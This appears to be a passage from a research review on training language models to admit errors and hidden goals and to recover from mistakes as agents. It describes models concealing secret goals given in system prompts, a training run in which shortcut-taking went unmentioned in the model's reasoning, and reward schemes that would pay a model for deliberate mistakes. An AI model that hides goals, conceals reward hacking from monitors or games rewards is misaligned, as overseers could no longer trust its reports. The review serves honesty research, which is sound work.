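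### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and tested whether it would then admit other misbehaviour. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, which gives 770 short conversations. For example, the user asks for the term for cell death due to injury or disease, and the model answers "necrosis" in one conversation and, wrongly, "apoptosis" in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

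The researchers trained the model on both of its replies, so it learned to give the false answer as well as to admit it.

They tested it on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret goal and told it to keep the goal hidden. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a secret objective. They scored its replies with F1, which combines the share of secret goals that it admitted (recall) with the share of its admissions that were true (precision):

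F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after. The trained model almost never claimed to have a secret goal when it had none. When it did have one, it revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details under further questioning, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still pursued the secret goals as often as before. The admissions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether its responses had been harmful, F1 was only 0.32 for one wording and 0.55 for another. Some of the goals were undesirable without being clearly harmful, which may partly explain the low scores.

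### Why training on admissions alone did little

Before this training, GPT-4.1 could already admit factual errors when asked. About 99% of the time, it correctly reported whether an answer was true, so the training seems to have taught it little about that task. But it went from always hiding its secret goals to nearly always admitting them.

To see which part of the training mattered, Li and colleagues masked the first reply, so that the model read the false answer but learned to produce only the admission. Most of the wider effect disappeared. The model revealed no details of its secret goals on any of the four tasks, and on two of them it became much worse at admitting that it had a secret goal.

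Their explanation is that training has little effect on something a model already does. In supervised fine-tuning, the direct push towards a token is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the honest word has a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01. If the probability is 0.72, the push is 0.28, which is 28 times as strong.

Training on the false replies seems to create this room for improvement. When the researchers trained the model only on the false replies, without the admissions, its accuracy in reporting whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%. Training on both replies would have to restore the honesty that the false replies undermine, and this larger correction may spread to other situations. These accuracy figures aren't token probabilities, so the calculation above only illustrates the idea. But some of the wider effect returned when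 Li and colleagues kept the mask and added an instruction to give a false answer, which supports the idea.

Masking wrong answers helped in training on corrected mistakes, where the model did not yet know how to recover. But the model trained to say that its answer was wrong could already do what the unmasked text taught.

Another possible explanation is that the training made the model less willing to follow system prompts. It followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's request 61% of the time, down from 72% before, and this drop came from training on the false replies. The system prompt told the model to hide its goal, so ignoring system prompts more often would also lead it to confess more often.

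Disobedience can't explain the whole effect, because the content of the admissions also mattered. Another experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the wider effect disappeared when the model was trained to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, and much of the effect returned when it was trained to call the answer true. The training seems to work by teaching a model to report what it believes, which fits Yang and Jia's finding that models retract answers when their internal signal indicates that the answers are wrong.

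### Planted errors against the model's own

Training a model to give false answers can lead it to answer new questions falsely. Li and colleagues' model did so on 39% of new questions of the same kind, though it reported accurately whether an answer was true 96% of the time. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this problem by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 made on its own.

They sampled ten answers to each question in a large multiple-choice set and kept the questions the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training used a wrong answer the model never gave, and the other used one it did. Both versions used the same questions and the same wording for the admissions. Li and colleagues call planted errors "on-policy" because training makes the model produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call them "off-policy" because the model would not have produced them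 before training.

The researchers then asked the models factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly:

| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1, asked again | 9% |
| Trained on its own errors | 11% |
| Trained on planted errors | 48% |
| Li and colleagues' original method | 43% |

Training on the model's own errors instead of planted ones removed nearly all of the side effect, but also much of the benefit. In one test, the researchers gave each model a right or wrong answer as a prefill, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on planted errors called wrong answers false 48 points more often than right ones, compared with 5 points for the model trained on its own errors, which was about the same as the original model. The model trained on planted errors was also far better at admitting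 secret goals.

Both trained models still reliably admitted errors under the milder pressure of being told to defend their answer, while the original model did not. So training on the model's own errors had some effect, though a narrower one.

### How the false replies could cause false answers

Each question appears twice in the training data, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the model fits the data best by giving each answer half the time. With planted errors, it has to raise the probability of an answer it never gave before to about 50%. The easiest way to do this across hundreds of unrelated questions may be to learn a general habit of answering falsely half the time, which is close to the 48% error rate.

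Training on the model's own errors requires a much smaller change in its behavior. If the model already gets a question wrong 40% of the time, that rate has to rise by only ten percentage points to reach 50%. These errors also come only from questions on which the model is uncertain, so the training does little to encourage false answers to questions it can reliably answer correctly.

Masking the first reply should prevent the side effect, because the model would not learn to produce the false answer. When Li and colleagues tested masking with planted errors, most of the wider honesty was lost. Chaurasia and colleagues do not report masking the first reply in either kind of training, so it is unknown whether doing so would change the comparison.

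Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and train a separate copy to answer questions about the original's transcripts. In Li and colleagues' tests, such a copy detected secret goals with an F1 of 0.90. Using a copy avoids the false answers, but the model that made the mistake no longer reports it.

### Why planted errors spread further

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why planted errors had a wider effect. The first is that a model partly believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them doesn't teach it to report what it believes. If so, training on mistakes the model rarely makes should work better than training on ones it makes often. They compared mistakes that made up 13% of the model's answers on average with ones that made up 65%, and found almost no difference in how well the trained models admitted secret goals.

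This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' results on hard questions, but the test was small. Its questions were also probably harder than those in the main comparison, because a model that gives a wrong answer 65% of the time can give the right one at most 35% of the time.

The results count against the second explanation, that the model learns only to reject answers it recognises as its own. When the researchers showed the two trained models wrong answers that neither would ever give, each model rejected 89% of them. When the wrong answers were of the kind the models did give, the model trained on its own errors rejected 47% and the one trained on planted errors rejected 27%.

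The better kind of error to train on may therefore depend on the purpose. Planted errors worked better for making a model admit a secret goal, while the model's own errors worked better for making it admit factual mistakes, which is closer to revising a first answer. Training on its own errors also did little damage to its accuracy. These results all come from one model, and mostly from a single training run per version.

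### When training targets the wording

In self-report fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of admitting a mistake. Reinforcement learning could instead reward a model for writing that it was wrong, but a result from Google suggests that this could change the model's wording without changing its behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

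The model doesn't seem to have taken fewer shortcuts overall. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If shortcuts also increased by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

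This run was small and was not part of training any production model. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though two runs are too few to be sure.

Rewarding a model for saying it was wrong could fail in the opposite way from the penalty in Google's result, by adding admissions that don't reflect real revision. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 point and writing "I was wrong" earns a bonus of 0.2. A model that gives the correct answer, 408, at once gets 1 point. A model that first writes 398, says it was wrong and then gives 408 gets 1.2, so it gains by making a mistake on purpose. The chart-drawing model in *MM-ReCoder* learned to make bad first attempts under a similar bonus for improvement.

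It would be safer to reward the model for correctly judging its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, but the size of the reward still matters. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a correct judgement earns c points. A model with a 60% chance of being right that tries its best and calls its answer right earns 0.6 + 0.6c on average. If it knowingly gives a false answer and admits it, it earns c, which is more when c is above 1.5.

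If a correct judgement earns 2 points (c = 2), the deliberate mistake scores higher than the honest attempt, 2 points to 1.8. If c is 1, the deliberate mistake scores lower, 1 point to 1.2. In this simple case, as long as a correct judgement earns no more than a right answer, a model never gains from a deliberate mistake, whatever its chance of being right.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes another approach, in which models are trained to admit undesirable behaviour in a second output, separate from the main answer. Rewarding admissions in the reasoning instead could make the reasoning a less reliable record of what the model did.

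## Whether trained recovery carries over to new tasks and to agents

Training on mistakes can improve a model's work even on tasks where no mistake was planted, and one computer-use agent kept some of that benefit outside its training environment. But full recovery is still rare when the mistake happened many actions earlier, and most of the evidence comes from small models or a single subject.

### Five tests of transfer

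Suppose researchers train a model to recover from planted slips such as "17 × 4 = 58". They could then test whether the skill carries over in five ways, each more demanding than the last:

1. New problems with the same kind of error: the model recovers from a planted slip in 23 × 36.
2. Errors from a new source: it recovers from slips that another model wrote or that it made itself.
3. No planted error: it solves more problems when it starts from the question alone.
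4. A different subject: it also does better at programming or law.
5. Long tasks with an old mistake: it finds that a figure it entered in a spreadsheet 20 actions ago was wrong, and repairs everything that depends on it.

A method can pass a harder test and have mixed results on an easier one. For example, Wang and colleagues made a model less sensitive to majority claims in new subjects. They also tested it on claims of authority, which its training had not included. The model kept its answer more often when the claim was wrong, but the gap between its accuracy with right claims and with wrong claims grew. Better results without a planted error are weak evidence of recovery on their own, because the model may make fewer mistakes to begin with. Researchers need to compare them with the results of an equal amount of ordinary training.

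Testing recovery from old mistakes usually requires an agent, a model that does a task by taking actions (such as clicking or running commands) and seeing the results. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recover from mistakes on a desktop computer, and in *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did the same on phones.

| Training | Hardest test passed | Result | Basis |
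|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, unsafe reasoning | No planted error | Safer on jailbreaks with nothing inserted | Mainly 8 and 14 billion parameters, safety |
| Kim and colleagues, own failed attempts | No planted error | Average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 44.5% | One model, 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics |
| Lim and colleagues, states around a mistake | No planted error | Success rose from 20.0% to 27.7% with mixed data | One model, 4 billion parameters, phone tasks |
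| Wang and colleagues, balanced claims | A different subject | Majority claims swayed answers less in four new subjects | Mainly 4 billion parameters, claims in the question |
| Tsui, correction traces | A different subject | Corrected more planted mathematical errors after mostly non-mathematical training | One model, 8 billion parameters |
| Chen and colleagues, recoveries from failed solutions | A different subject | Beat ordinary training by 0.7 to 2.2 points in programming | Two models, 7 and 14 billion parameters |
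| Hu and colleagues, recoveries by agents | Long tasks, in part | Completed a few tasks up to 15 actions after its own mistake | One model, 35 billion parameters |

Chen and colleagues' method has only a small lead in programming, and harder training problems could explain it. Tsui's result is better evidence that correction itself can carry over to another subject, because Tsui measured corrections and not just right answers. The effect of self-report fine-tuning carried over further, from factual errors to hidden goals, but the training taught a model to admit things rather than revise them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small model, although their method would be most useful for frontier models, which already solve most of their training problems.

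### Why agents are a different case

A model can correct a wrong answer to 17 × 24 by writing 408. An agent that has already ordered 398 items instead of 408 also has to change the order and any document that used the wrong number. Some actions, such as a payment or a sent message, may be impossible to undo.

An error message or an unexpected screen can reveal a mistake that an agent would not have found by rereading its own reasoning, but mistakes often produce no such sign. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar but created them in the computer's local calendar instead. Every click worked and all five events appeared, but nobody received an invitation.

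Hu and colleagues had annotators label 619 failures by six agents. Of the original mistakes, 57% were in planning or perception, and only 19% were faulty actions such as misdirected clicks. Mistakes took a median of 17 actions to become obvious.

### Training on 8,577 recoveries

Hu and colleagues started from MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated office worker's computer, and linked the tasks so that later steps depended on earlier results. They knew the right value at each step, so they could trace a failure to the action that caused it. They then collected recoveries as follows:

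1. They restore the computer to its state just after the mistake, or up to 25 actions later.
2. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tries to finish the task with a hint about the mistake. The hints become more specific if it fails, and a teacher model makes one attempt if none of them works.
3. The researchers keep the first attempt that passes an automatic check of the finished task, and remove the hint.

They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 8,577 of these recoveries, masking the history that contained the mistake.

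More practice on similar tasks could have helped by itself, so the researchers trained another copy on the same number of tokens from successful, error-free runs of the same workflows. In the table, the clean-start columns give success within three tries. The other columns are averages over states that followed the original Qwen model's mistakes.

| Training | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start | Mistakes noticed | Requirements met after a mistake | Tasks completed after a mistake |
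|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 24.1% | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Successful runs | 13.8% | 28.4% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% |

On MyPCBench, training on successful runs raised the model's score by 4.6 points and training on recoveries raised it by 15.3, so extra practice explains less than a third of the second gain. The recoveries may also have taught the model more about the tasks themselves, since the hints pointed to information it had missed.

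MyPCBench supplied the tasks for the training workflows, so Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on live websites, is the better test of transfer. On Odysseys, training on recoveries beat training on successful runs by 6.5 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.6 points, so chance could explain it. The 10.8-point improvement over the untrained model is less likely to be due to chance.

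### Noticing an old mistake and repairing its effects

The trained model noticed many more of the original model's mistakes, but it rarely went on to complete the task:

| Actions since the mistake | Mistake noticed, before → after training | Task completed within three tries, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% → 41.5% | 1.2% → 4.7% |
| 5 | 21.4% → 37.0% | 0% → 3.5% |
| 10 | 23.9% → 38.6% | 0% → 2.7% |
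| 15 | 18.5% → 34.2% | 0% → 1.8% |
| 20 | 14.3% → 30.8% | 0% → 0% |
| 25 | 15.6% → 29.0% | 0% → 0% |

Even after 25 actions, the trained model met 14.3% of the task requirements, up from 3.9% before training. It repaired or finished part of the work, but never all of it.

Every history in the training and the test contained a mistake, so the figures for noticing mistakes may only show that the model learned to be suspicious of any earlier work. Its better results from a clean start suggest that such suspicion did little harm, but only a test with error-free histories could show whether the model can tell good work from bad.

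Other agents also often noticed a mistake and then left the affected data unchanged, or corrected only some of the consequences. Averaged over six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent noticed the mistake and 12.2% when it didn't. Similarly, on logic problems, GPT-5-mini usually recognised that a fact weakened a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway.

An older mistake can be easier to notice but harder to repair. GPT 5.5 noticed 16.2% of mistakes after 20 actions and 21.0% after 25, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents see only their 20 most recent screenshots. After 25 actions, the effects of a mistake may be clearer, but the agent can no longer see the screenshot that shows its cause. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Kimi-K3 became worse at both noticing mistakes and completing tasks,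 and the older mistakes came from a smaller, different set of failures.

The trained model could also take over from other agents. Immediately after a mistake by Kimi-K3, it completed 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. For EvoCUA-32B's mistakes, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%. After 20 actions, both agents did better on their own failures than the trained model did. These comparisons don't include the untrained Qwen model, so they don't show how much of the trained model's success came from training.

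### When reasoning helps an agent recover

Reasoning at length doesn't reliably help an agent recover. Lim and colleagues replayed failed phone tasks up to the first mistake and had other models continue from there. On 80 cases that people had checked, turning on reasoning lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate from 41.3% to 27.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 27.5% to 45.0%.

Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to training in the target setting. The two models that improved, GPT-5.6 Terra and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks with screens and apps. The four models without such training did worse or changed little. Both improvements also appeared in a larger set of 312 cases labelled by a model.

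Their figures for two model families complicate this explanation:

| Model | After a mistake, without → with reasoning | Clean start, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.8% → 16.3% | 41.3% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.0% → 17.5% | 36.3% → 11.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.0% → 30.0% | 56.3% → 41.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.5% → 37.5% | 56.3% → 62.5% |

The smaller GUI-Owl model presumably had similar training to the larger one, yet it recovered less often with reasoning. Reasoning also changed clean-start success in the same direction for all four models, so it seems to have affected how well they used a phone in general rather than recovery in particular.

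MobileRun, a program that makes a model reassess the screen and plan again, produced a larger improvement without any training. It raised Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate after a mistake from 27.5% to 67.5%.

The best outside help depended on when the mistake happened. For mistakes in the first three steps, returning to the state before the mistake raised success by 8.8 points, while supplying a good next action instead of a bad one made almost no difference. From the seventh step onwards, returning raised success by 3.4 points and supplying a good action raised it by 5.9. This is encouraging for tasks where an agent can't undo its actions, although the agent still needs to find the right next action.

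### Mixing mistakes with ordinary work

Lim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,400 examples, using a variant of GRPO in which another model scored proposed actions without carrying them out.

| Training examples | Success from a clean start | Success after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary phone use | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Only states just after a mistake | 18.5% | 30.8% |
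| A mixture, including states just before a mistake | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that training only on states after a mistake makes a model worse from a clean start, and that mixed data avoids this. But the percentages correspond to 65 test cases, so the fall from 20.0% to 18.5% is one case, and the improvement after a mistake is six. The training data and the tests also both came from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar apps.

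Findings in mathematics are mixed too. Chen and colleagues trained one model on 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries, and it scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, while a model trained on 10,000 recoveries alone scored 60.0%. But when Kim and colleagues added ordinary, harder problems to the failed attempts in their training data, average accuracy fell from 44.5% to 42.3%. Including some ordinary work may keep a model from revising too much, but these experiments don't establish how much is needed.

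### Recovery learned without planted mistakes

Agents can also get better at recovering without planted mistakes in their training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on multi-turn tasks and rewarded only the final result. They then collected 191 histories that ended in a failed tool call, about half from a trained model and half from its base model, and had both models take the next action in each.

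The trained model corrected 79 of the failed calls (41.4%), and the base model corrected 52 (27.2%). In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't accept instead of repeating it. Both models started from identical histories, so better decisions earlier in the task can't explain the difference. But a failed call usually produces an error message, so this mainly tests how well a model repairs a failure that has already been flagged.

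Zhu and colleagues found the same advantage after planting mistakes in two other tasks: FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling through the ice, and programming, where the model sees test results after each attempt.

| Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after a planted mistake where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
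| Tasks completed after a planted mistake, base → trained | 38.6% → 51.3% | 22.9% → 38.5% |

The trained model's individual actions were no better than the base model's in ordinary states, so its advantage after a mistake doesn't just reflect better decisions overall. These comparisons used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the planted mistakes may differ from those it would make itself.

Recovery also takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of the programming tasks in at least one of eight tries, compared with 34.0% for the base model. With all the turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the base model 48.3%. They warn that relying on later corrections is risky where actions are irreversible, because an agent may take a damaging action before it corrects itself.

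Varying the turn limit during training reduced this weakness. The resulting model solved 38.1% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, and its individual actions improved. A tight limit leaves less room for retries, so success depends more on careful early actions. But an agent can replace a bad attempt at a programming task, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave when its actions are hard to undo, such as making payments or deleting files.
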